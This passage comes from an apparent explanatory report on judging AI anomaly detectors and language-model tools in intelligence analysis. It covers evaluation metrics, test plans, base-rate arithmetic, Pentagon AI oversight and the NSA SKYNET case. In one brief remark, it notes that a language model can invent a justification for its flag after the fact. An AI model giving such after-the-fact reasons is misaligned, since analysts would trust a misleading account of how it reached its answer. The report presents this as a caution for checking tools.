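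Affiliation-F1 looks less impressive still beside the score for guessing, which in Lyu's test had a median of 0.68 for a single random attempt. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), published in November, points out that even VUS scores can rise by chance if researchers widen the tolerance around each anomaly. It borrows a correction from another field:

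adjusted score = (score − random score) ÷ (perfect score − random score)

If random flags would have scored 0.68 on the same data, this formula reduces an affiliation-F1 of 0.75 to (0.75 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.22. An analyst can apply the formula to any published figure if the vendor reports the score for random flags.

These corrections have not produced an agreed ranking of detectors. The 2026 conference paper *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* states that it is still unclear which methods perform best, largely because evaluations are flawed.

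### Language models as detectors

Zhou and Yu ran an early systematic test of whether general language models can spot anomalies without special training. They gave four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, artificial series with known anomalies. Some anomalies were values far outside the normal range, while others were unusual only in context, such as a sudden change in a trend or in the rhythm of a repeating pattern.

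The models found simple anomalies, but the researchers saw no evidence that the models understood subtle, realistic ones. Most did better with a chart than with the same data as numbers, and shortening a series from 1,000 readings to 300 also helped. Asking a model to reason step by step made its results worse. An analyst who wants a chatbot to recheck data might therefore do better to upload a plot than to paste in the numbers, although all four models are now old.

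Specialised software did better in most later tests. In *AnomSeer* (2026), a small model trained for this task beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Zhou and Yu's benchmark. Liu, Luo and colleagues tested open models on simulated spacecraft data with inserted faults, such as a sensor stuck on one value. The models did well on single signals, though not as well as the best specialised methods. On several signals together, the accuracy of their alarms was close to random guessing. Giving the models a few solved examples helped a little. Letting them look up background documents did not help, and in a case from a real spacecraft it made false alarms worse.

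That finding matters for fused intelligence, where the suspicious feature is often a combination, such as a normal speed on an odd course after an unusual port call. The test data were artificial in that half of the readings were anomalous.

Language models may be more useful for writing a detector than for acting as one. In October, *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra write detection software in repeated rounds and compared the result with Time-RCD, a specialised model. On each of three measures, Time-RCD did better on 11 or 12 of 16 datasets. But of the five datasets with several signals, the written detector did better on at least three by every measure. A person can also read a written detector's code and run it again on other data, which isn't possible with a remark in a summary.

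General models err in different directions on different tasks. *TSQueryBench* (2026) found that models tended to report too many anomalies when a series contained several. On video, models tended to report too few.

### Video, satellite images, ships and insiders

*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (March 2026) tested Gemini and GPT models on short clips of surveillance video. In a range of configurations, precision was about 87 to 98 per cent, but recall was only about 1.5 to 26 per cent. Alarms were usually right, at least with this test's mix of clips. But even at their best the models missed roughly three-quarters of the abnormal clips, so the absence of an alarm is very weak evidence that nothing abnormal happened.

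Telling the models which kinds of behaviour to look for helped considerably. In one Gemini configuration with one-second clips, recall rose from 11 to 26 per cent, while precision fell from 95 to 90 per cent. An analyst can do something similar by replacing "Is anything unusual here?" with a list of specific things to look for, although the list will not help with a threat that nobody thought of.

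Missed objects are also the harder problem in satellite and drone imagery. When Maven's users review its labels, they can reject a box around the wrong object, but nothing shows them a vehicle the software didn't box. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery, so people can't search everything the software passed over. Errors can then spread to language models used to find patterns across detections. If snow makes trucks harder to recognise, the software detects fewer of them, and a language model's summary could wrongly report that a unit has left.

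Finding ships that do not broadcast combines image recognition with record matching. Software detects hulls in a satellite radar image, tries to pair each with an AIS position, and labels any hull left over as "dark". The label may be wrong because the bright spot in the image is a platform or a rock, or because the pairing failed. A ship that last reported 40 minutes before the image and travels at 15 knots could be 10 nautical miles from its reported position. If the software searches only within five nautical miles, it will miss the match and label a broadcasting ship dark. Many small boats are also not required to carry a transmitter, so an unpaired hull can be correctly detected and still lawful.

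Insider-threat software compares employees' logins, searches and downloads with their own past activity or with that of colleagues in similar jobs. A new assignment, a colleague's sick leave or a deadline can change an employee's activity in ways that look like the start of a theft. Testing the software is difficult because real cases are scarce. Liu, Luo and colleagues describe a shortage of labelled faults even in engineering, where engineers can confirm a fault's physical cause. The shortage is likely to be worse for spies, since only those who were caught enter the records, and a detector trained on those records has no examples of spies who were never caught.

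### What to ask about a flag

The system should show the actual values behind a flag and the group or history it compared them with. A ship travelling at 7 knots might be compared with its own voyage, ships of the same type or everything in that stretch of water. An analyst can often resolve the flag by trying another reasonable comparison. If the ship's speed is unusual compared with its own past but normal compared with nearby ships, local conditions are the more likely explanation.

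**What period does the baseline cover?** Both its length and its dates matter. Eight hours may be too short to include one normal port approach, and eight weeks may include a storm or the first days of a war. The analyst can look for a slow change by comparing this month with the same month a year ago as well as with last week. If the agency added a sensor or changed its data supplier between the periods compared, the comparison isn't valid until someone removes the new source from the count.

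What the analyst should check depends on the method that raised the flag. For a rule, the analyst needs its exact wording. For a statistical detector, the score and threshold show whether the case was extreme or barely over the threshold. A classifier's owner should be able to say what examples it was trained on and when. If a language model made the remark, the analyst should ask for the calculation behind it and run that calculation separately, because the model can invent a justification afterwards. If there is no calculation, the analyst should treat the remark only as a suggestion about where to look.

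To check whether a flagged ship's behaviour is new, the system's owner can run the same detector, with the same settings, on last month's data. If it flags the ship at the same place on every trip, the behaviour is routine for that ship, although it could still be illegal, such as regular smuggling. If it flags 40 other ships for the same reason, the analyst should look first for a shared cause such as weather or a failed receiver. If the ship did the same thing last month without a flag, the detector, its baseline or its data must have changed, and the analyst needs to find out which before writing that the ship's behaviour is new.

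## Measuring error rates on the agency's own data

The checks so far help an analyst judge a single answer. To learn how often a tool is wrong, an agency has to test it on its own records. The test plan below combines standard statistics with inferences from the failures described earlier, and uses invented numbers. The evidence on official testing comes from US laws and directives, an audit of defence projects and a British directive.

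### Why public scores do not transfer

A benchmark score measures how a tool performed with one set of tables, questions and users, and an agency's own are different. Its columns may hold undocumented codes. Its staff also use ordinary words in special senses, so "asset" may mean an informant or an aircraft, and "contact" may mean a person or a radar blip. Most public benchmarks also assume a single user who is allowed to read everything, so they don't measure how a tool performs when access rules hide half of the relevant reports.

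Precision also falls when the event is rarer in the agency's data than in the test set. A detector with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate has a precision of 67 per cent if a tenth of the test cases contain the event. In the earlier example of 10,000 voyages, where one in 500 carried prohibited cargo, the same detector's precision was 3.5 per cent.

Results also depend on the form of the test. Palmieri and colleagues contrast two tests of language models on cyber threats. In one, GPT-4o answered 91.25 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72.24 per cent. The other followed a real analyst's workflow, in which the models had to sort a stream of open-source material, search further and draft a report. No model described complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard that analysts would accept. The reviewers also found that systems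 that choose their own tools had been tested only when nobody was trying to deceive them.

### Collecting questions and answers

The test should start with real questions from analysts. Testers can draw some at random from the tool's logs and others from requests that analysts answered without it, because the logs mostly contain questions that people already thought the tool could handle. Testers should keep the original wording, even if it is vague or misspelled.

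Each question then needs a verified answer. Two analysts who haven't seen the tool's output can work it out separately from the original records, and a third can settle disagreements. A similar procedure left errors in about half of the BIRD examples that Jin and colleagues audited, so testers should also recheck every question where the tool's answer differs from the reference answer, and a sample of those where the two match.

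Correct answers change as late reports arrive, so testers should freeze a copy of the data and store the correct answers with it. They should run each question from at least two accounts with different permissions, and write a separate correct answer for each. If restricted facts appear in the answer to the less privileged account, the agency has a security breach as well as a test failure. The vendor and the staff who adjust the tool should not see the questions, because they might tune the tool to this test.

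Some test questions should have no answer in the data. They might concern a ship that doesn't exist, a fact that isn't in any table or an event after the date of the frozen copy. A tool that declined every question would get full marks on these, so testers also have to count how often a tool declines answerable questions. Suppose a tool declines 45 of 50 unanswerable questions and 30 of 150 answerable ones. It invents only five answers, but its users miss one in five of the answers available in the data.

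### Planting known anomalies

Recall is hard to measure on real data because nobody knows how many true cases the system missed. Testers can estimate it by planting cases in a copy of the data. For example, they might delete nine hours of position reports from a real ship's track and see whether the detector flags the gap. It is best to make the change in the raw feeds, so the case also passes through entity resolution, where a false split could hide the gap.

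Recall is probably higher on planted cases than on real ones, because planted cases are often easier to catch. Testers can plant only what they can imagine, and the detector's designers probably imagined much the same things. Testers also tend to make the anomaly large and leave the rest of the record tidy. Their edits can leave traces that may help the detector, such as a gap that starts exactly on the hour. A real smuggler may know roughly what the agency looks for and keep every silence just under six hours.

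Several steps make the test more realistic. Someone outside the detector's team should design the cases, which should range from obvious to barely detectable to show where detection starts to fail. Testers can also replay confirmed past cases as they appeared in the data at the time, although these include only people who were caught. A red team (staff who play the adversary) can try to get a ship past the detector.

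Planted cases can't be used to measure precision, because the testers decided how many true cases to add.

### Testing each step and the whole chain

To test one step, testers give it correct input and score its output. Suppose query translation and retrieval each succeed 90 per cent of the time, while fusion and the written summary each succeed 95 per cent of the time. If the steps fail independently and any failure spoils the answer, the chain succeeds about 73 per cent of the time:

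0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.731

Failures overlap if the same hard questions, such as those about ships with several old names, cause errors at every step. With complete overlap, the chain would succeed 90 per cent of the time, as often as its weakest steps. If no two steps ever failed on the same question, it would succeed only 70 per cent of the time (100 − 10 − 10 − 5 − 5).

Only a test of the whole chain shows the actual rate. A result of 60 per cent, below this range, would suggest that some steps do worse on the imperfect input they get in practice than on clean test input. A result above 90 per cent would mean that later steps correct some earlier errors. Testers should check the list of records behind each answer as well as the total, because errors can offset one another, as in the faulty port query that returned 26 ships instead of 24.

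### Repeating questions and retesting after changes

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers should ask each question several times in fresh sessions. Suppose testers ask 100 questions five times each, and the tool gets 80 per cent of its answers right. It might get the same 80 questions right every time and the other 20 wrong every time. Or it might have an 80 per cent chance of being right on each attempt, in which case it would get all five attempts right on only about 33 questions (100 × 0.8⁵). Asking a question twice would often expose errors in the second case but never in the first.

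A change to the model, prompts, data feeds, search index, access rules or detection threshold can change the error rate. Removing Anthropic's models from Maven, as ordered, is one change that calls for a retest. According to CSIS, Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, meaning it can run on different companies' models. But in the data fusion study described earlier, a prompt that worked well for one model failed badly with another. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said the department will never again depend on a single model, so switching models may become routine.

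Testers should compare the old and new models question by question. An invented result for 200 questions might look like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 146 | 14 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 22 |

The old model got 160 questions right and the new one 164, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the new model failed on 14 questions that the old one had answered correctly. If most of those involve Persian ship names, the new model will cause problems for analysts who cover Iran, despite its higher total. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so running a short, fixed set of questions every week can reveal unannounced changes.

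### What a small test can show

Suppose a detector catches 54 of 60 planted anomalies, a recall of 90 per cent. Another 60 cases of the same kind might have given a slightly different result. A 95 per cent interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 such tests. The Wilson method, a standard formula for percentages, gives a range of about 80 to 95 per cent here, so the detector might miss anywhere from one such case in 20 to one in five. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many cases. If the detector caught 216 of 240, the range would be about 86 to 93 per cent.

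Overall recall can also be much higher than recall for one type of case. If the 60 cases consist of 15 each of four types, all six misses could be of one type. Recall for that type would then be only 60 per cent, with an interval of about 36 to 80 per cent. None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that planted cases are easier to find than real ones.

An agency can look for missed cases by auditing a random sample of the records that the software did not flag. If it examines 300 and finds no missed cases, 1 per cent of the unflagged records may still be true cases, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain none about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). In 100,000 unflagged records, that would be 1,000 missed cases. When an audit finds no missed cases, dividing 3 by the number of records examined gives a good approximation of the upper limit on the share missed, at 95 per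 cent confidence.

An audit of 300 records is almost useless for rare threats. If 0.2 per cent of records are true cases, as in the voyage example, software that never flagged anything would pass the audit about 55 per cent of the time (0.998³⁰⁰). To show that the miss share is at most 0.02 per cent, auditors would have to examine about 15,000 records and find no misses.

Auditors can make better use of their time by sampling more of the records that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. They must then weight the results by the number of records in each group. Audits will still find few of the threats that the detector scores as ordinary, such as the weapons part on a scheduled freighter, so the agency needs planted cases as well.

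### Flags that nobody resolves

All of these measurements depend on ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of what happened. For many flags, nobody ever obtains it, because the ship sails on, the analyst moves to a more urgent task, or a closer look would expose a source.

Suppose a system raises 500 flags in a year, analysts pursue 100 of them, and 40 prove right. Reporting a precision of 40 per cent would be a mistake, because the analysts probably chose the flags that looked most serious. The true figure could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if none of the other 400 flags was right, to 88 per cent, if all of them were.

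Investigating a random sample of the neglected flags narrows this range considerably. If investigators resolve 50 of the 400 and find five right, the best estimate is that 40 of the 400 are right. This brings the estimated total to 80 of all 500 flags, or 16 per cent, with an interval of about 11 to 25 per cent.

The verdict on a resolved flag may still be unreliable. "Cleared" could mean that inspectors opened every container or that someone glanced at a photograph. A "confirmed" flag may rest on a report that someone wrote because of the flag, which is another form of circular reporting. The record should state how investigators reached each verdict and keep unresolved cases separate. Counting unresolved flags as false alarms makes precision look too low, while leaving them out usually makes it look too high.

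### Official testing in the United States and Britain

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a rare outside review of the Pentagon's safeguards, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026. The report explains that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office writes the guidance on Responsible AI, the department's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, and that the armed services and defence agencies have to carry it out. A 2022 plan set out 64 actions, and Military Times reports that 29 were incomplete in April 2026. The office's Responsible AI division, whose job includes testing and monitoring, had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation.

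GAO also surveyed ten defence organisations in the summer of 2025, asking each about one AI project. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency were among them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment. The other three, mentioned earlier, did not know. Six respondents said their offices had identified operational risks. Four said theirs had not, which could mean that the projects are low-risk or that nobody has looked closely.

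KJZZ reports that four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's six Responsible AI principles, although some of the ten projects were at an early stage. GAO cautions that the ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February. The reported findings concern safeguards, so they don't show how often any of the ten systems is wrong.

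Bot Mutiny reports two survey responses that matter for the test plan above. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where an agency would need to test software that searches classified data. The Air Force said that its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency. This is less of an obstacle because whole-chain tests need only questions and answers, but testing each step requires access to the intermediate output, which an agency may have to demand in the contract.

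The Pentagon's principles encourage verification and real-time monitoring, but they come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ that the memo is "not a department instruction". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy creates a board that can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery, unless the requirement is set by law. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth includes test and evaluation among the areas where the department now treats barriers as "operational risks".

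Parts of the strategy could also help testers. GAO notes that it calls for metrics on how new AI affects missions. The strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, orders up-to-date catalogues of data at every classification level, which testers could use to find collections that a tool fails to search.

Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk to national security than imperfect AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that effective testing helps the military manage risks and helps operators understand a system's limits. These positions conflict less over retests than over first tests. Building a set of verified questions takes a lot of expert time, but rerunning it after a model change takes far less, so skipping a retest saves little time.

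Intelligence agencies have a firmer legal duty to test. A federal law published on GovInfo calls for policies on continuous monitoring, when to retrain or retire a model, audits, and testing for vulnerability to attack. The policies must also cover how agencies set performance objectives and enforce them in supplier contracts. PolicyRisk's summary of the law adds that they must provide for tracking linked systems when models change, and that a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies must set risk-based testing standards. The Pentagon's waiver board should not be able to lift these duties for defence agencies that also do intelligence work, because it can waive only requirements that no statute imposes.

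The intelligence agencies also have a directive on AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It was signed on 17 January 2025 and later received technical amendments. While the directive was still a draft, John Beieler, then the agencies' AI chief, told The Washington Times (2024) that it would require them to have robust testing and documentation.

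Apart from one clause, ODNI's *ICD 505* does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. It also does not apply to testing a product to decide whether to buy it, so an agency could choose a product based on tests that the directive does not govern.

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its AI rules in a directive, JSP 936, in November 2024. The directive covers AI projects from planning through testing to use, and requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. It does not set a maximum error rate. NATO allies also use Maven, according to CSIS, but an American test result would be only a starting point for them, because their data, languages and access rules differ.

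## Working out how likely a flag is to be right

A test like the one in the previous section gives a detector's recall and false positive rate. An analyst needs to know how likely a single flag is to be right, which also depends on the base rate. The same calculation combines these three numbers for classified and unclassified data. The voyages below are invented, and most of the published figures come from computer security, but leaked slides from the National Security Agency (NSA) give some error rates measured on classified data.

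### From counts to Bayes' rule

Suppose software screens 100,000 voyages, 10 of which carry prohibited cargo. Its recall is 90 per cent, so it flags 9 of the 10. Its false positive rate is 1 per cent, so it also flags about 1,000 of the other 99,990 voyages. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 flags are right, a precision of about 0.9 per cent.

Bayes' rule is the same count, written with shares instead of numbers of ships. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a paper on detecting fraudulent websites, gives it in this form:

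precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction is the share of all voyages that are both guilty and flagged, 0.9 × 0.0001, or 0.00009. The bottom is that share plus the share that are innocent and flagged, 0.01 × 0.9999, or about 0.01. Dividing the top by the bottom gives about 0.0089, so about 0.9 per cent of flagged voyages are guilty.

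The software flags only 1 per cent of innocent voyages, yet innocent voyages make up 99 per cent of its flags. Mistaking the 1 per cent false positive rate for a 99 per cent chance that a flag is right is called the base-rate fallacy.

| Case | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original error rates | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| False positive rate of 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
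| Original error rates, but only 500 voyages, 5 of them guilty | 4.5 | 4.95 | 48% |

Better recall would hardly help. Catching all ten smugglers would raise precision only from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent, because the thousand wrong flags would remain. To support a claimed false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, a vendor would have to show that the software screened about 30,000 innocent voyages without flagging any, according to the rule for zero results in the previous section.

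### Adding later evidence

A precision of 0.9 per cent is only the starting point for an investigation. To add further evidence, it is easier to work with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Before screening, the odds that a voyage is guilty are 10 to 99,990, or 1 to 9,999. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

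The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the voyage is guilty than if it is innocent. For the flag, it is 90 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 90. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9,999 by 90 gives 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, which is again a probability of 0.9 per cent.

Suppose a satellite image then shows the flagged ship sitting lower in the water than its declared cargo would explain. If this is true of 80 per cent of guilty ships and 4 per cent of innocent ones, the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds rise to 20 to 111, a probability of about 15 per cent. Suppose a dock worker also reports unlisted crates. If that report is independent of the image and is also 20 times more likely when the ship is guilty, the odds rise to 400 to 111, a probability of about 78 per cent.

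Suppose the second item is instead a partner agency's report based on the same satellite image. Once the analyst has the image, that report is just as likely whether the ship is guilty or innocent. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 15 per cent. An analyst who mistook this circular reporting for new evidence would put the probability at 78 per cent, making a weak case look strong.

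Much evidence falls between these extremes, because one innocent fact can explain two findings. A ship that picked up heavy machinery at the last minute might both sit low in the water and carry crates that aren't listed in its papers. If, once the analyst has taken the image into account, the dock worker's report is only three times as likely for a guilty ship as for an innocent one, the probability rises to 35 per cent instead of 78. The flag can also overlap with later evidence. If the detector already used the ship's depth in the water, the image may add little.

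Checks that find nothing suspicious are also evidence. With the figures above, an image showing a normal depth is about five times as likely for an innocent ship as for a guilty one (96 per cent against 20). If one check supports the flag and another with the same error rates doesn't, the probability that the flag is right rises only from 0.9 to 3.6 per cent. An analyst who runs ten such checks on an innocent ship has a 34 per cent chance of at least one suspicious result, so reporting only that result would be misleading. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) similarly argues that when systems screen for matches on many attributes, coincidences accumulate and quickly overwhelm the real signal.

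Likelihood ratios in real cases are usually estimates, but an analyst can at least check how common a finding is among ordinary ships. If 10 of 50 ordinary ships sit lower in the water than their papers suggest, the finding can be at most about five times as likely for a smuggler's ship as for an ordinary one, even if every smuggler's ship sits low.

### How the argument entered security work

Intrusion-detection software searches a computer network's logs for signs of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson argued that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful such software can be. A journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks.

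If a detector caught every attack and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 100,000, about 66 per cent of its alarms would be right. If it caught only 70 per cent of attacks, 58 per cent of its alarms would still be right. But if it wrongly flagged one harmless event in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be right.

Axelsson compared this standard with published tests. The anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high, while some systems that looked for known attacks came close to the standard. He cautioned that his base rate was an assumption and that his model treated all attacks as equally easy to detect. He also wrote that proving detectors could not meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they could.

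The effect still appears in recent tests. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) tested software for finding attacks, including the secret use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. On a dataset with few attacks, several models had an F1 score of about 0.97, averaged across harmless and hostile events and weighted by the number of each. Yet about 57 per cent of the events they flagged were harmless.

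The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) that automated terrorist identification is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". When no one has a clear idea of what a threatening pattern looks like, an unusual pattern will far more often be innocent than threatening, and the false leads would overwhelm any reasonable number of investigators.

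The council also explained why success in detecting credit card fraud does not carry over to finding terrorists. A bank has fairly complete records, often learns whether a suspicion was right, and can clear up a mistake by contacting the customer. Agencies looking for terrorists rarely have any of these advantages. The council still saw a use for data mining (searching large databases for patterns) when the search is based on patterns from past plots or on specific ideas about how an attack would have to be prepared. The results could help agencies decide where to send scarce investigators, but should never be the only basis for an arrest, a search or a denial of rights.

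### The dispute over SKYNET

The best-known case is SKYNET, an NSA programme that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani mobile phone records. The Intercept (2015) published slides about it that Edward Snowden had leaked. The main presentation, *SKYNET* (NSA, 5 June 2012), describes a search through about 55 million selectors, meaning phone numbers or similar identifiers, for phones that behaved like those of known couriers. The software analysed travel and calling patterns rather than the content of calls.

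The NSA tested a classifier on seven known courier phones. It hid each one in turn, trained the classifier on the other six and a sample of ordinary phones, and checked whether the classifier could find the hidden one. At a setting that missed half of the couriers, the false positive rate was 0.18 per cent. The rate fell to 0.008 per cent when the NSA added phones from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" to the training data.

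Across 55 million phones, these rates would produce 99,000 false flags at 0.18 per cent and 4,400 at 0.008 per cent. Precision also depends on the number of couriers, which is not public. If there were 100, the better version would find 50 of them among about 4,450 flags, a precision of 1.1 per cent. If there were 1,000, precision would be about 10 per cent.

Criticism grew in 2016 after an Ars Technica article, which Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) summarises. Critics pointed to the 99,000 people who might be mislabelled and suggested the NSA might use the results to choose targets for drone strikes. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said the test would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing.

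The slides show that the NSA hid each courier phone before looking for it, which answers part of this criticism. But seven phones are far too few for a reliable test. Finding four of seven would be compatible with a true recall of 25 to 84 per cent, and the result would be a poor guide to how well the classifier finds couriers who behaved differently from those seven. Ball told SC Magazine that the type of classifier was good, but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

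The figure of 99,000 also assumes that the NSA would act on every phone above that threshold. For the full 55 million, the published slides include counts only for the highest scores. The NSA already had six of the 100 highest-scoring phones under surveillance, and 21 of the top 500. A random 100 would include 0.13 such phones on average. Jim Treinen of the security firm ProtectWise told SC Magazine that the software was probably advisory and that he expected, or at least "would hope", that human analysts made the final decisions. Both this and the suggestion that the results led to strikes are guesses about how the NSA used the software. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions, and it had described the results as preliminary in its slides.

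Whether a flagged person was already under surveillance is also a poor test of guilt, because the earlier suspicions may have been wrong. One slide identified the highest-scoring traveller between Peshawar and Lahore as probably Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. It listed a terrorist watch-list number for him and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders as a reporter.

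The public does not know why he was on the watch list. But if the reason was his contacts with militants, the watch-list entry and the SKYNET score were not independent evidence, because his work as a journalist explained both. An analyst who multiplied their likelihood ratios would have become much too confident that the flag was right.

### Objections to the base-rate argument

Defenders of data mining have mostly questioned the argument's assumptions rather than its arithmetic. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, wrote that most technical critiques assumed overly simple data, classifiers and system designs. Their own simulation, designed to be more realistic, showed that a hypothetical system could be substantially more accurate and less damaging to privacy. Taipale (2007) told the US Senate that many critics who cite false positives misunderstand data mining.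 Even if a simulation shows that a better design is possible, an agency still has to measure whether its own system achieves it.

Agencies also rarely screen everyone. If a tip or a known smuggling route narrows 100,000 voyages to 500 that include five of the ten smugglers, the base rate is 100 times higher and precision rises to 48 per cent, as in the table above. This is a good reply, but narrowing the search has two drawbacks. The other five smugglers are never screened, so the system catches an average of 4.5 of the ten instead of nine. The false positive rate may also rise, because innocent ships on a smuggling route often resemble smugglers. If it rises from 1 to 5 per cent, precision falls from 48 to about 15 per cent.

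*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect in software that looks for attacks on AI agents (language models that use other programs to carry out tasks). With attacks fixed at 2 per cent of cases, one detector's precision was 11.7 per cent when all the harmless cases were ordinary, but 3.9 per cent when they were all of a kind harder to tell from attacks. A false positive rate measured on all shipping may therefore be too low for a list of ships already under suspicion.

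A ranked list can also be useful even if most of its entries are wrong. In the original voyage example, a flagged ship is about 89 times more likely to be guilty than a ship chosen at random. A team that can inspect 50 ships per round would find a smuggler about once in 200 rounds if it chose at random from all voyages, but nearly every second round if it chose at random from the flagged ones. Starting at the top of the list would do better still if ships with higher scores are more likely to be guilty. By the NSA's own measure, a random search would have had to cover about 4,600 phones, instead of 100, to find six that were already under surveillance.

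Whether this is good enough depends on the alternatives. The blog The Noisy Channel (2008), responding to the National Research Council's report, noted that every data mining technique produces false positives and raised the question of whether such techniques work better than the other options. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for network alarms, where acting on all of them is expensive but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The probability needed to justify acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, so a precision high enough for a second look at a photograph may be far too low for boarding a ship.

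### When nobody knows the base rate

Analysts often have no reliable base rate, especially for rare and secret activities. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes stating the assumed base rate whenever a precision figure is reported. An analyst can also recalculate the precision for each base rate that seems plausible.

The base rate, recall and false positive rate must all refer to the same unit, so the first step is to find out whether the software's rates are per voyage, per hour or per something else. A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent per voyage means that one innocent voyage in 1,000 is flagged. At 0.1 per cent per hour, a 30-day voyage has 720 chances of a false flag, and if errors in different hours were independent, 51 per cent of innocent voyages would be flagged at least once.

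Past cases can then suggest a range for the base rate. Random inspections are the best source, and confirmed cases give a minimum. The analyst should also choose a comparison group that fits the ship, such as freighters on the same route, as long as the false positive rate comes from a similar group.

The next table uses the original recall of 90 per cent and false positive rate of 1 per cent. Each added finding is independent and 20 times as likely if the ship is guilty as if it is innocent.

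| Base rate | Flag alone | Flag and one finding | Flag and two findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 2% | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 15% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 64% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 95% | 99.7% |

Even a wide range of estimates can settle some questions. At every base rate in the table, the flag alone is more likely to be wrong than right, so the analyst can reject the claim that the ship is probably smuggling without a better estimate. With one finding added, the probability runs from 2 to 95 per cent depending on the base rate, so it is worth looking for better data on past inspections or investigating a random sample of similar flags, as in the previous section.

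An analyst can also work out how common smuggling would have to be for the flag to be more likely right than wrong. Because the flag's likelihood ratio is 90, more than one voyage in 91 would have to involve smuggling if there were no other evidence. On a route with 3,000 voyages a year, that is at least 33 voyages. Someone who knows the route may be sure the real number is lower without knowing exactly what it is. If there is also an independent finding that is 20 times more likely for a smuggling ship than for an innocent one, the break-even point falls to one voyage in 1,801, or about two a year on the same route.

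## Reading the machine's stated confidence and reasons

An analyst who has measured error rates can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a flag is right. Many tools also display their own confidence figure, and a language model will give reasons for its answer on request. Published tests of these figures and reasons use unclassified questions from medicine, forecasting, mathematics and economics, so they apply to intelligence work only by analogy. The probability scales at the end of the section are official American and British rules.

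### Four numbers that can appear as "confidence"

The first is a detector's score, such as the distance score described earlier. Some software rescales it to run from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.87 cannot be read as an 87 per cent chance until someone has compared such scores with outcomes. In the sanctions-list test above, rule-based software gave records of two different men a score of 0.98.

A language model also calculates a probability for each word, or part of a word, that it could write next. This probability measures how likely the wording is, not whether the claim is true. If a model divides its probability among "missile parts", "rocket components" and "weapons material", each phrase gets a low probability even though all three make much the same claim. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) notes that this variation in wording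 makes these probabilities unreliable measures of confidence.

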